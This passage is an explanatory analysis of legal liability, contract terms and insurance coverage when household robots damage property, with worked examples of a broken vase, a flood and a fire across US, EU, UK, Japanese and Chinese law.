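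### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive. It would have eased the burden of proof for people who had to prove fault in cases involving certain AI systems, and given them access to information. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October over whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake, while the centre-right said the EU already had enough rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. However, product-liability law already covers an exploding charger and would also cover an exploding robot.

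The withdrawal matters more for claims outside product liability. A housing company with a damaged ceiling can't use the new Directive, and neither can a customer whose hired robot cleaner breaks a lamp because its operator was careless. Both may have to prove fault under national law, possibly without the maker's records.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old EU rules. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people in general are entitled to expect, and safety covers risks to property as well as to people. A robot is clearly a product, but standalone software may not be, so a claim against a separate company that trained the robot's control policy would be uncertain.

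The Act allows no compensation for property damage of £275 or less. A $200 vase is worth roughly £150, so its owner would have to rely on negligence or the sales contract. Above the threshold, the claimant recovers the whole amount, including the first £275. The property must be of a kind ordinarily meant for private use, and the claimant must mainly use it that way.

British claimants don't get the new EU presumptions, but judges can infer a defect from what happened. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a cyclist fell after his handlebar broke, and the Court of Appeal held that he didn't need to prove exactly what was wrong with it. That reasoning would help after a battery fire but less with the flood, because the Act gives makers a defence if the defect did not exist when they supplied the product. A company could argue that the later update introduced the fault, so the neighbour would be wise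 to claim negligence as well.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing these rules. According to CMS's *Product Liability Reform in the UK*, the Commission will consider whether AI and other new technology require new rights to compensation. The government has said it will consider updating the law across the whole United Kingdom.

The Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement with the EU, requires Northern Ireland to follow the new Directive without waiting for that review. According to CMS, the Northern Ireland Assembly's Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee found that the new law differed significantly from the old one but would not have a significant negative effect. Once the necessary regulations are in force, people in Northern Ireland will be able to bring strict-liability claims for damage too small to qualify in England,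 such as a cheap broken vase.

### Japan and China

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 makes manufacturers and importers liable if a defect injures a person or damages other property. It sets no minimum loss, so it covers a broken vase, and businesses can claim too. A product is defective if it lacks the safety it should ordinarily provide. The Act applies only to movable things, so it covers software in a robot but not software on its own. It contains no presumptions like those in the new EU law, but Japanese courts can infer a defect. An Osaka court did so in 1994, before the Act took effect, after a television caught fire in ordinary use. If a robot started flooding kitchens after an update, its owner would have more difficulty, because the Act requires the defect to have existed when the maker delivered the product. The owner might have to prove negligence under the Civil Code instead.

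China's Civil Code lets a claimant sue either the producer or the seller of a defective product, and those two then settle who bears the cost. The Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property, or a failure to meet mandatory safety standards, and sets no minimum loss. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court confirmed that a buyer whose property is damaged can claim for the defective product as well as for other property. An owner whose robot set fire to the house could therefore claim for both in the same case, which American and European product-liability law would not allow. Chinese consumer law also puts the burden of proof on the seller when a flaw appears within six months in durable goods such as computers and washing machines. This rule probably covers household robots, though a court would still have to decide whether a single broken vase is evidence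 of a flaw. Producers have a defence if the defect did not exist when they put the product into circulation, so claims over faulty updates are difficult in China as well.

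## Contract terms and how the cost is shared

An owner with a good product-liability claim may still recover very little if the robot's contract terms limit what the maker owes. The EU forbids such limits on product-liability claims (see the previous section). In the United States, courts usually refuse to enforce them when a product injures somebody, but are more likely to enforce them when it only damages property.

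### How to read the terms

To find out who pays, a buyer should look for these clauses:

- A liability cap sets the most the maker will pay, however large the loss.
- A waiver of consequential damages rules out compensation for losses that follow from a fault. In American sales law, these include damage to the buyer's other property, such as the vase.
- An indemnity obliges the buyer to reimburse the maker if someone else, such as the neighbour, makes a claim.
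- A dispute clause fixes where the buyer can bring a claim, and may replace the courts with private arbitration.

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) contain all of these except an indemnity. They cap liability at the customer's deposit, which was $200 at launch, for negligence as well as breach of contract. Read literally, the cap would limit 1X's liability for a $760,000 fire to $200.

That reading is doubtful, because these terms cover a place on a waiting list. To get the robot, the customer must accept separate Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at purchase. No public copy appears to exist as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether 1X has raised, dropped or kept the cap. Customers can cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, and they should ask for the Terms of Sale before then.

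Terms for developers' robots are harsher. Menlo Research, a Singapore company, sells a 35 kg humanoid called Asimov 1 as a kit. Menlo Research's *Sale Agreement* (2026) requires the buyer to reimburse the company for any property damage "caused by or related to" the robot while the buyer owns or controls it. The agreement caps the company's own liability at the order amount but sets no limit on the buyer's indemnity. If the neighbour recovered $6,000 from Menlo for the ceiling, Menlo could bill the buyer for that and its legal fees, apparently even if a design fault had caused the flood. The 90-day warranty excludes software and doesn't apply if the robot malfunctions but every component is sound, so it leaves out practically every loss from a learned action.

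Hello Robot, an American company, makes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with an arm. The company's *Terms of Sale* disclaim all responsibility for property damage from any use of the robot. Buyers must declare that they are developers or integrators and will use it in a non-residential environment. A buyer who uses it at home breaks the contract and has agreed to cover the resulting losses.

| | NEO (pre-order) | Asimov 1 kit | Stretch 4 |
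|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's liability cap | Deposit | Order amount | Amount paid or owing |
| Buyer's indemnity | None | Any damage related to the robot | Buyer's breaches, acts and omissions |
| Home use | Yes | Indoors, but "not a consumer product" | No |
| Disputes | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Mediation, then arbitration, in Singapore | Arbitration in Martinez, California |

A protection plan may cover only the robot itself. The plan included in iRobot's Select membership for robot vacuums covers breakdowns and some accidental damage to the vacuum, but it excludes "consequential loss of any nature", so it would not pay for a ruined carpet.

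### When American law enforces these clauses

Sales law comes mainly from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under the Code, a merchant who sells a robot implicitly promises that it is fit for its ordinary purpose. The seller can disclaim that promise in conspicuous wording, and can exclude consequential damages unless a court finds the exclusion unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. The Code presumes the exclusion is unconscionable when consumer goods injure someone, but not when they damage property, so an owner whose robot broke a vase would have to persuade the judge that it was.

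The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 adds some protection for household products. A maker that gives a written warranty can't entirely disclaim the implied warranty, but it can usually limit the implied warranty's duration and can still exclude consequential damages. Whether the Act applies to Menlo's kit depends on how people normally use such products, not on Menlo's statement that the kit is not a consumer product. Menlo may well be right, though, since the buyer has to assemble and program the kit.

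Some states go further, such as Massachusetts, which doesn't let sellers of consumer goods disclaim the implied warranties or limit the remedies for breaching them. This is why 1X warns that "some states" don't allow certain limits. Federal rules require a very similar sentence in consumer warranties that exclude consequential damages.

1X also limits its disclaimers to what New Jersey law permits. It is probably responding to a New Jersey statute on consumer contracts, which bars companies from writing that some terms may be void in some places without specifying which are void in New Jersey. 1X's wording doesn't specify that, so it may not satisfy the statute.

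Signing away a product-liability claim in tort is harder. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), a driver crashed a new car and blamed its brakes. The California Supreme Court held that the dealer's contractual limits did not affect its strict liability, but that case involved injuries to the driver and a passenger. The Third Restatement takes the same approach to injuries but leaves courts to decide whether a buyer can give up a claim for damage to other property.

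The owner of a burnt house could therefore have to contest a cap on the maker's liability. If a court enforced a cap equal to NEO's price, the owner would recover $20,000 of the $760,000, or less than 3 percent. An insurer that took over the claim would generally face the same limit. Courts commonly refuse to enforce liability limits in cases of fraud, deliberate harm or gross negligence, so the owner might avoid the cap if the maker knew a battery was dangerous and kept selling it.

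None of these clauses binds the neighbour, who never agreed to them. The neighbour can still claim $6,000 from the maker, but the maker may then use an indemnity to recover that money from the owner. Many courts read an indemnity narrowly when the company relying on it was at fault, and a consumer could also argue that an indemnity as broad as Menlo's is unconscionable.

Courts usually enforce arbitration clauses because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state rules against them. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court enforced a clause that barred class actions, in a dispute over about $30 in tax on a phone advertised as free. Embodied's *Moxie Rental Program Agreement Terms and Conditions*, for a children's companion robot, already include both an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver. If 5,000 robots with similar terms each broke a $200 vase, each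 owner would have to bring a separate claim. Many arbitration clauses still let customers sue in small-claims court.

### Buying, subscribing and hiring

The way a household pays for a robot affects who has to take care of what.

| | Purchase | Subscription | Cleaning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the robot | Customer | Depends on the contract | Usually the company |
| Maintenance | Mostly the customer | Often the company | Company |
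| Control of the work | Customer chooses chores | Customer chooses chores | Company, within the customer's limits |
| Main claim for a vase | Product liability | Product liability | Negligence or breach of contract |

A buyer has to keep the robot in good condition, respond to recalls and use it sensibly. A subscription can move some of this work back to the company. Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* describes the NEO subscription as a lease with a six-month minimum, which suggests that 1X will keep ownership. If 1X also keeps responsibility for repairs, a subscriber could blame the company for a worn hand that it should have found in an inspection. iRobot's members, by contrast, own their vacuums, which stop working if the membership ends.

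A liability cap based on what the customer has paid can protect subscribers less than buyers. Under a formula like Hello Robot's, a NEO buyer could recover up to $20,000, but a subscriber who had made six payments could recover only up to $2,994. Damage of $6,000 to the subscriber's floor would exceed the cap until the thirteenth payment.

Hiring a cleaner moves most of the duty of care to the company. The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that a person controls Tau's robot throughout each visit and that an adult must stay in the home, though not to supervise. The customer can put a room, a corner or a glass cabinet off-limits. If the robot hits an off-limits cabinet, Tau will struggle to argue that its operator took reasonable care. The customer will find it harder to claim for a vase they didn't mark off-limits, but people don't normally have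 to tell a cleaner which belongings to be careful with.

Tau keeps the robot's microphones off, so the operator can speak to the customer through the robot but can't hear a reply or a spoken warning. Anyone present can stop the visit, but the customer loses the $30 unless Tau decides to refund it. Because Tau makes it this hard to warn the operator, it has a weak case for blaming a customer who said nothing.

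The customer still has to mention hidden dangers. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that Tau's deep cleaning includes getting behind kitchen appliances, so a customer who knows that the dishwasher hose is loose should tell the company. If something breaks, the customer should ask Tau to preserve its records, which include video, robot data and every movement the operator commands. Privacy-minded customers might ask Tau to delete the footage, but that could destroy the best evidence.

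Gatsby, another San Francisco service, gives the customer even less control. According to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*, Gatsby's robot worked alone in a customer's apartment for about three hours. Nobody was there to stop it, so the company would be almost entirely responsible for its movements. Before booking either service, a customer should ask whether it pays for breakages and up to what amount.

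### The companies behind the maker

A maker that compensates a household may try to recover the money from a supplier. This is easiest when a part, such as a battery cell, was clearly faulty. But contracts between businesses often cap liability, and courts enforce these caps more readily against businesses than against consumers. If the robot maker accepts a cap equal to the $300 price of each battery, and one battery burns down a house at a loss of $760,000, the maker recovers $300 and bears the other $759,700. The household didn't sign that contract, so it could instead sue the battery company in tort.

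Recovering money from the supplier of a learned model is harder. Under the Third Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective. The supplier can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and doing so made the product defective. A model supplier will probably argue that it sold a general model, and that the robot maker trained it further, connected it to a particular arm and decided which chores to allow.

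The maker and the model supplier might disagree about how much of the flood damage each should pay for. The hand failed to turn towards the tap in 4 of 200 tests before the update and in 50 of 200 afterwards. If the supplier wrote the update, the maker could attribute the 46 additional failures, 92 percent of the 50, to the update and ask the supplier for $5,520 of the $6,000. The supplier could answer that the maker should have run those 200 tests before sending the update to customers. A court could reasonably divide the loss between them, unless their contract already did.

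Some robot makers may have no recourse against the developers of the software they use. Physical Intelligence, an American developer of robot policies, released the code for its π0 model in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides software "as is" and excludes most liability. A start-up that builds a household robot on such code saves money on development but takes on nearly all the risk.

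A robot service puts another company between the customer and the manufacturer. Suppose a cleaning company buys its robots from a manufacturer and fits them with claws of its own design. The cleaning company might have a claim against the manufacturer if a leg joint failed, but probably not if a claw dropped a plate. In either case, the customer can claim against the cleaning company without first settling whether the manufacturer is responsible.

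If the remote operators work for the robot's maker, as 1X's do, the maker has no outside teleoperation company from which to recover costs. A maker that hires such a company should require it to carry insurance for its operators' mistakes and to keep session logs. Without the logs, the maker would have trouble proving whether the operator, the network or its own software caused the damage.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

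Contracts and current law determine who pays now, but not who should. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed an influential answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Applied to household robots, the argument runs as follows:

1. The law should keep the combined cost of accidents and their prevention as low as possible.
2. Whoever has to pay for a loss will try to prevent it if prevention costs less.
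3. The maker can prevent most losses from learned actions at the lowest cost, because one improved policy reaches every robot.
4. The maker should therefore pay for them.

Owners can also prevent losses, so the third premise needs checking against numbers. The robot in the section on American law does 3,650 chores in five years and breaks $183 worth of things. A more careful policy costs $100 per robot and saves $146. If the owner instead spent 20 seconds clearing away fragile objects before each chore, that would take about 20 hours, worth about $400 at $20 an hour, and save at most $183. The maker can therefore prevent this damage at lower cost. But if the risk is a single vase that always stands on the edge of a shelf, the owner can prevent the loss more cheaply, because moving the vase once takes ten seconds.

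A buyer who doesn't mind a few breakages could agree to cap the maker's liability in return for a lower price. But the buyer can't tell whether the discount is fair without knowing how often the robot breaks things, and usually only the maker knows that. A neighbour whose property the robot damages gets no discount at all. Even if the maker paid for every breakage in this example and passed on the whole cost, NEO's price would rise by less than 1 percent.

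### Strict liability or negligence?

Under a negligence rule, a maker that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why this can lead to too much of a risky activity. The maker has a reason to be careful but no reason to consider the remaining losses when it decides how many robots to sell or which chores to allow.

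Suppose a carefully trained robot still causes a $6,000 flood once in every 100,000 sink chores. If 10,000 of these robots each do one sink chore a day, they will cause about 36 floods a year, costing roughly $219,000. A maker that had to pay for all of them might stop its robots from using taps in empty homes, but a maker liable only for negligence would save nothing by doing so unless a court decided that reasonable care required it.

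Liability without fault has a practical advantage when a robot runs on a learned policy, because a court wouldn't have to decide whether the maker had collected enough recordings or trained the network properly. Existing product liability law only partly avoids those questions, since the claimant must still prove a defect.

Owners might become careless if the maker always paid. The usual solution is to reduce compensation when the owner ignored an obvious danger. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that for widely sold products, market pressure and regulation may already make companies careful, while lawsuits add high legal costs. Those costs are a good reason to keep $200 disputes away from lawyers. But market pressure works only if customers hear about accidents, and hardly anyone records minor damage such as a broken vase. A simple duty on makers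 to pay small claims, with the robot's logs as evidence, could avoid most of the legal costs.

### Makers that can't pay

Any rule that makes the maker pay depends on the maker having money. Shavell described the difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an accident has probability *p* and causes a loss *L*, a company with assets *A* expects to pay

$$p \times \min(L, A)$$

Suppose a start-up has $2 million and a battery fault could burn down five houses, at $760,000 each. The damage would total $3.8 million, but the start-up can lose only $2 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about half as much on prevention as the risk justifies, and some victims would go unpaid.

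Companies that make home robots sometimes fail. Embodied, the maker of Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after an investor withdrew. iRobot, which had sold tens of millions of robots, sought bankruptcy protection a year later. Property damage caused neither failure, but a household with an unpaid claim would be in the same position whatever the reason.

One response is to make the owner pay when the maker can't, as the AI LEAD Act might. That may help the neighbour, but it charges the owner for a fault they could neither see nor repair. Compulsory liability insurance for makers would be fairer, and it would leave money for claims if a maker went bankrupt. High premiums could keep small companies out of the market, but without insurance, the neighbours of a start-up's customers carry part of the start-up's risk.

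### The owner's control over the room

Makers can fairly point out that the owner decides where a vase stands, which chores the robot does and whether anyone stays at home. By this argument, whoever controls the robot's surroundings should pay for accidents in them.

The argument works for unusual dangers, such as an open tin of paint on a chair. It is much weaker for ordinary ones, such as a vase, because the company chose to sell its robot for use in homes, where these are common. The owner also can't easily predict which arrangements will cause a learned policy to fail, especially after an update. The maker can test for this, and it can stop the robot from working in a room that looks too unfamiliar.

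Some makers try to give the owner more control through written requirements. Menlo Research requires direct supervision during all operations, with an emergency stop always within reach. This would probably prevent the flood, because a person standing at the sink has several minutes to notice the tap. It might not save the vase, because if an arm moves at half a metre per second and the owner takes three quarters of a second to react, the arm travels nearly 40 cm (15 inches) before it begins to stop. A duty to supervise should therefore make the owner responsible only for losses that a supervisor could realistically prevent.

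### Calo's case for open robots

The section on American law mentioned Ryan Calo's proposal to protect makers from some claims over what users do. Calo developed it in *Open Robotics* (2011) for open robots, which people can adapt freely. Calo argued that open robots are more useful because outsiders can write software for them and find uses that the maker never imagined. But the maker can't foresee or control all those uses, and if it had to pay for the resulting damage, it might lock the robot down or not sell it.

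The strongest objection to the immunity is that a neighbour whose property is damaged may be left with a claim against a hobbyist who has no money. The immunity also removes some of the maker's incentive to build in limits, such as a maximum grip force, that would protect property whatever software the user installs. A legislature could address both problems by granting immunity only to makers that include such limits and by requiring users who change the software to carry insurance.

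Contracts already treat some modified robots this way. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2023), customers who license a research tool for programming the robot's joints acknowledge that the robot may behave unexpectedly. That is reasonable for a laboratory that trains its own controller, but it would not be for a NEO owner, who chooses chores from an app while 1X trains the policy. Calo's argument does not justify immunity for 1X in that case.

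Dividing the cost would be harder if owners can teach the robot by demonstration. Suppose an owner shows it how to clear a table and it later sweeps a vase onto the floor. The owner supplied the example, but the maker designed how the robot learns from it. It may be fairest for the owner to pay part of the loss only if the demonstration was careless, for example if the owner pushed objects aside instead of moving carefully around them.

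## Which insurance policy pays

A household's own home insurance may pay for the damage before a court rules or the maker pays. Of the three invented losses, ordinary policies normally cover the fire, cover the neighbour's ceiling only if the owner is legally responsible, and don't cover the vase. A few insurers now sell policies written for robots, but nearly all of these policies are for businesses.

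Home insurance combines first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses, with liability cover, which pays only for other people's. Liability cover would therefore never pay for the owner's vase, floor or house. In most first-party claims the policyholder pays an initial amount, called the deductible in the US and the excess in Britain. Liability cover often has no deductible, so a visitor's vase can be better insured than the owner's. Nationwide's *Contents insurance*, a British example, offers up to £5 million when the policyholder is legally responsible for injuring someone else or damaging their belongings.

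### Two real wordings

Many American insurers base their policies on a standard form called HO-3, of which Insurance Services Office's *Homeowners 3* (1999) is an older edition. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Homeowners HO 00 03 03 22 Revisions* (2022), the current form covers a household's belongings against 16 listed causes ("named perils") and the building against any direct physical loss that the form doesn't exclude ("open perils"). PropertyCasualty360's *Homeowners Perils* (2016) explains that the policyholder must show that the cause is on the list under named-perils coverage, while the insurer must show that an exclusion applies under open-perils coverage.

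The British example, Homeprotect's *Your Home Insurance Policy Booklet*, describes a policy underwritten by AXA. The policy covers the building and its contents against listed causes, and offers cover for accidental damage as an extra.

The American figures below are based on a $1,000 deductible, and the British ones on sample excesses from the booklet. At 75 pence to the dollar, the British losses are £150 for the vase, £4,500 for the ceiling and £570,000 for the fire.

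### The vase

An HO-3 homeowners policy doesn't cover the vase. It lists "falling objects" as a covered cause of damage, but only if the object first damages the roof or an outside wall, and it never pays for the falling object itself. In an example from PropertyCasualty360, a marble statue topples onto a coffee table indoors, and the damage isn't covered.

Households can buy open-perils cover for their belongings, such as the form described in PropertyCasualty360's *HO 00 14 Homeowners 14 Contents Comprehensive Form* (2021). But these policies often exclude breakage of glassware, porcelain and other fragile items unless a listed event, such as a fire, caused it. Even without that exclusion, a $200 loss is below the deductible.

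The Homeprotect policy defines accidental damage as damage caused by the policyholder, household staff, a third party other than a contractor, or wild animals. Damage caused by a robot may not meet this definition. A robot isn't household staff, because the booklet defines staff as people the policyholder employs under a contract. The owner could argue that they caused the damage themselves by telling the robot to clear the table. If a remote operator was steering the robot, the owner could argue that the operator was a third party, but the insurer might answer that the operator was a contractor.

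If the insurer accepted the claim, it would subtract a £149 excess and pay £1. Any voluntary excess would remove even that.

Homeprotect excludes damage from contractors' work, so a British customer with this policy would have to claim against the cleaning company if a hired robot cleaner damaged their property.

### The flood

The owner's liability insurer pays for the neighbour's ceiling only as far as the owner is legally responsible. If a jury put 30 percent of the blame on the owner, as in the section on American law, the insurer would pay the owner's $1,800 share. If the owner wasn't careless, the insurer would normally defend the claim but pay nothing.

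The neighbour can avoid this dispute by claiming on their own policy, if it covers leaks from other homes in the building. With a $1,000 deductible, they would receive $5,000 and could try to recover the rest from whoever was responsible.

A contract may also require the owner to reimburse the maker, as Menlo Research's does. An HO-3 policy generally excludes liability that comes from a contract, except under some written agreements in which the policyholder took on someone else's liability before the accident. An owner who has signed such a contract should ask the insurer whether the exception applies.

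If the water also did $6,000 of damage to the owner's own floor, HO-3 should pay $5,000. Its building cover excludes mechanical breakdown and latent defects, but PropertyCasualty360 notes that it still covers a loss that follows from an excluded one, unless another exclusion applies. The form also expressly covers accidental overflow from a plumbing system.

The British policy covers less. It covers water that escapes from fixed pipes, boilers, tanks, toilets and kitchen appliances, but its list doesn't include sinks or taps. Its accidental-damage cover for buildings excludes overflowing water, with an unattended bath as the example. The owner could argue that the water came from a fixed pipe, but the insurer would have the better argument, because the pipe was sound and the sink overflowed. The owner would pay the whole £4,500 if the insurer was right and £500 if it wasn't.

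### The fire

Both policies cover fire, so the household would have one of the smallest bills for the largest loss. Under HO-3, the insurer would pay $759,000 of the $760,000. Under the British policy, the household would pay £398 in excesses, £249 for the building and £149 for the contents. Home insurance can also pay for the burnt robot, which an American product-liability claim wouldn't.

These figures assume that the household bought enough cover. If it had understated the rebuilding cost and paid only 75 percent of the correct premium, Homeprotect might pay only 75 percent of the claim, leaving the household about £142,500 short.

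The booklet also excludes damage "caused by poor or faulty design or workmanship". Read literally, this could exclude a house fire that started in a badly designed robot. That would surprise most policyholders, and British law resolves ambiguous consumer terms in the customer's favour. Still, an expert report that proves a design defect against the maker could also give the insurer a reason to refuse the household's claim. This is less of a problem under HO-3, which covers later losses such as a fire.

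| Loss | Household pays under HO-3 | Household pays under the British policy |
|---|---|---|
| Vase, $200 (£150) | $200 | £149 or £150 |
| Neighbour's ceiling, $6,000 (£4,500) | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Owner's floor, $6,000 (£4,500) | $1,000 | £500 or £4,500 |
| Fire, $760,000 (£570,000) | $1,000 | £398, if the insurer accepts the claim |

Coverage is also weak for gradual damage. HO-3 excludes wear and tear and "marring" of the building, and damage by the household's animals. PropertyCasualty360 suggests that a dog's repeated scratching at a door is wear and tear, while a dog that suddenly bites open tubes of paint may give the owner a good claim. By the same reasoning, an insurer could refuse to pay for a floor that a robot scuffed over six months, but should pay for a hole it punched in a wall.

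### Moving the cost to the maker

After paying for the fire, the insurer can seek repayment from the maker through subrogation, as Homesite is doing with Wyze. If the insurer proves that the robot's battery was defective and recovers everything, the maker pays the full $760,000 and the household gets its $1,000 deductible back. If the insurer recovers only part, state law and the policy determine how the insurer and the household split the money.

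If a court enforced a $20,000 cap in the sales contract, the insurer and the household would pay the other $740,000. The insurer would eventually pass its share on to customers, most of whom don't own a robot.

HO-3 lets policyholders waive their rights against someone in writing before a loss, so agreeing to a cap on the maker's liability when buying a robot shouldn't affect the household's cover. Signing a release after a fire, for example in exchange for a free replacement robot, is riskier because it might destroy the insurer's claim against the maker. The insurer could then refuse to pay or ask for its money back.

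Subrogation is worthwhile only if the expected recovery exceeds the cost of pursuing it. Suppose the insurer has a 60 percent chance of winning. Its expected recovery for the fire is about $455,000, which easily justifies spending $100,000 on experts and lawyers. For the neighbour's ceiling, the insurer paid $5,000 and its expected recovery is $3,000, so it would lose money on a $4,000 expert report. Makers are therefore likely to face insurers' claims over fires much more often than over kitchen floods.

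### A policy for robots at home

On October 29, 2026, the insurer Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux announced a British household policy for humanoids. According to Simms (2026), in *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover*, it covers:

- damage to the robot, and theft of it
- sudden damage that the robot causes to the home or belongings
- the owner's liability if the robot injures someone or damages property
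- emergency recovery or safe disablement after a sudden malfunction.

The second item would solve the problem with the definition of accidental damage, because it allows the robot itself to be the cause. The policy should therefore cover the vase in principle, although the excess may be more than the vase is worth. It may also cover the owner's floor if the insurer regards two hours of running water as "sudden".

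The full policy wording does not appear to be public as of early December 2026. Before buying, a household should ask about the excess, the limits, and whether the policy covers damage from hacking, mistakes by remote operators and chores done while nobody is home. The policy may have few holders so far, since Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) says domestic robots are expected in British homes from 2027.

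Owners who keep an ordinary policy should ask the insurer to list the robot in writing. Homeprotect requires customers to list portable electronic gadgets worth £1,500 or more. It excludes damage to many motorised devices, but not to robotic lawnmowers. Its policy booklet doesn't say how it would classify a humanoid.

### Policies for businesses

Tokio Marine & Nichido, a Japanese insurer in the same group, planned to start selling AI robot insurance in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the policy covers repairs, third-party injury and property claims, and the cost of replacement workers or rented robots. *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein* (Ziegler, 2026) confirms that the policy is for companies.

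*Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* (An, 2025) reports that Ping An, CPIC and PICC had all launched robot cover since September 2025. Ping An's covers production, operations, and research and development. PICC's covers damage to the robot and liability to third parties, including from cybersecurity incidents. (Re)in Asia's *Emerging risks* describes a CPIC product that covers production, sales, leasing and use, which businesses can buy by the day, week or month. That could suit a company that rents out robots, but neither report describes a policy for a family.

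Axis's American programme insures companies that make or deploy autonomous robots. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*, it covers property damage from failures of AI navigation or perception, and physical damage after a hacker takes over the controls. It also covers companies that built another firm's faulty sensor into their robots.

In Hong Kong, Zurich (2026) announced in June that it would build insurance into robots that its partner YAS sells to businesses such as shopping malls and construction firms. The insurance covers repairs and, unusually, deductibles under the customer's other policies. A similar product for homes could cover the vase, which the owner has to pay for under ordinary insurance.

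Business policies can still help households indirectly, because a start-up whose robots cause several fires may not have enough money of its own to pay every victim. Anyone who hires a robot cleaner should ask the company for proof of liability insurance and check whether it covers damage to the customer's belongings.

### What the AI exclusions exclude

An AI exclusion removes cover for losses that involve artificial intelligence. Two trade press reports appear to conflict on how common these exclusions are.

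In September 2026, Andrew Hill of the insurance broker WTW called them relatively uncommon, Garlick reports in *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*. PYMNTS reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and that regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests.

Both can be true. Hill was advising brokers on businesses' insurance programmes, which include cyber, property and several kinds of liability cover. The American requests concerned general liability, which is also business insurance. The 80 percent is a share of requests, and an approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, so the figure doesn't show how many customers have one in their policy.

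Neither report mentions an AI exclusion in home insurance, and the lists of causes and exclusions examined above from HO-3 and the Homeprotect booklet don't contain one. Other home policies might, as might an endorsement (an extra page that changes the standard terms).

For households, older policy wording may matter more than AI exclusions. Hill advises brokers to check whether a policy requires a human to be responsible for the event. Homeprotect's definition of accidental damage comes close to requiring this, because it lists only people and wild animals as causes. The definition can therefore have the same effect as an AI exclusion without mentioning AI.

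Hacking can create another gap in cover. Hill describes a case in which a robot damages property after a cyberattack, but the property policy excludes cyberattacks and the cyber policy excludes property damage. Homeprotect excludes damage caused by viruses or malware. An intruder who logged in with a stolen password might use neither, so the owner could argue that the damage is covered.

An AI exclusion in a small maker's own policy could also leave a household unpaid. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* tells business customers that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims, and advises them to check their policies for "exclusion drift". This advice is sensible, particularly because Chubb itself has asked to exclude AI-related damage.

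### Setting a price without past claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but nobody has reliable loss rates for household robots with arms. A simple formula for the annual premium is

$$P=\frac{\lambda s(1+m)}{1-e}$$

Here λ is the expected number of claims per robot-year, *s* is the average payment after the deductible, *m* is a margin for uncertainty and *e* is the share of the premium that covers the insurer's expenses.

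Suppose an insurer looks at claims for appliances and human cleaners and guesses that robots will cause five claims per 1,000 robot-years, with an average payment of $8,000. The expected cost is $40 per robot per year. A 50 percent margin raises this to $60, and if expenses take 35 percent of the premium, the premium is about $92.

The insurer can then combine its guess with experience. If it gives the guess the same weight as *b* robot-years with *a* claims, and then observes *x* claims in *n* robot-years, its new estimate is

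$$\hat\lambda=\frac{a+x}{b+n}$$

With *a* = 5 and *b* = 1,000, one claim in the first 500 robot-years lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 percent a year and the premium to about $74. Ten claims would raise the estimate only to 1 percent, although the observed rate would be 2 percent. Giving the guess less weight would make the price respond faster, but a few unlucky claims could then move it too far. Pricing is also harder after a software update, because the earlier robot-years may be little help in predicting how often the updated robots will cause claims.

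Published prices are consistent with this kind of educated guess. PYMNTS reports that Tokio Marine & Nichido's premiums are about 20 percent higher than those for conventional industrial cover, which looks more like a margin added to a familiar product than a price based on measured robot risk. Short policies, such as CPIC's, let an insurer change the price sooner if its guess was wrong.

Home insurers could borrow a more precise method from car insurance. According to the same article, the insurer Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50 percent less per mile when the car's self-driving system is engaged. If the maker shared usage records, a home insurer could charge one hourly rate when a robot's learned control policy is running and another when a remote operator is in control.

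Insurers also face the risk that many robots will fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 robots, each with a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a $6,000 flood. If the floods are independent, the insurer should expect about 50 a year, costing $300,000, and would rarely see more than about 70. But if a bad update made one robot in ten flood a kitchen, there would be 1,000 floods costing $6 million. YAS's *Axonex security-robot fleet* warns of the same danger from a single faulty update. An insurer has to keep money in reserve for such a year or buy insurance of its own, and either raises the premium.

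### Will premiums make robots safer?

Insurers could make household robots safer. Because they pay for the damage, they may study robots carefully and charge more to cover dangerous models. Buyers would then prefer models that are cheaper to insure, which would push makers to improve their robots. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes a general version of this case, arguing that insurers can sometimes control risk better than governments. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, is more sceptical because insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to reduce risk, in its view.

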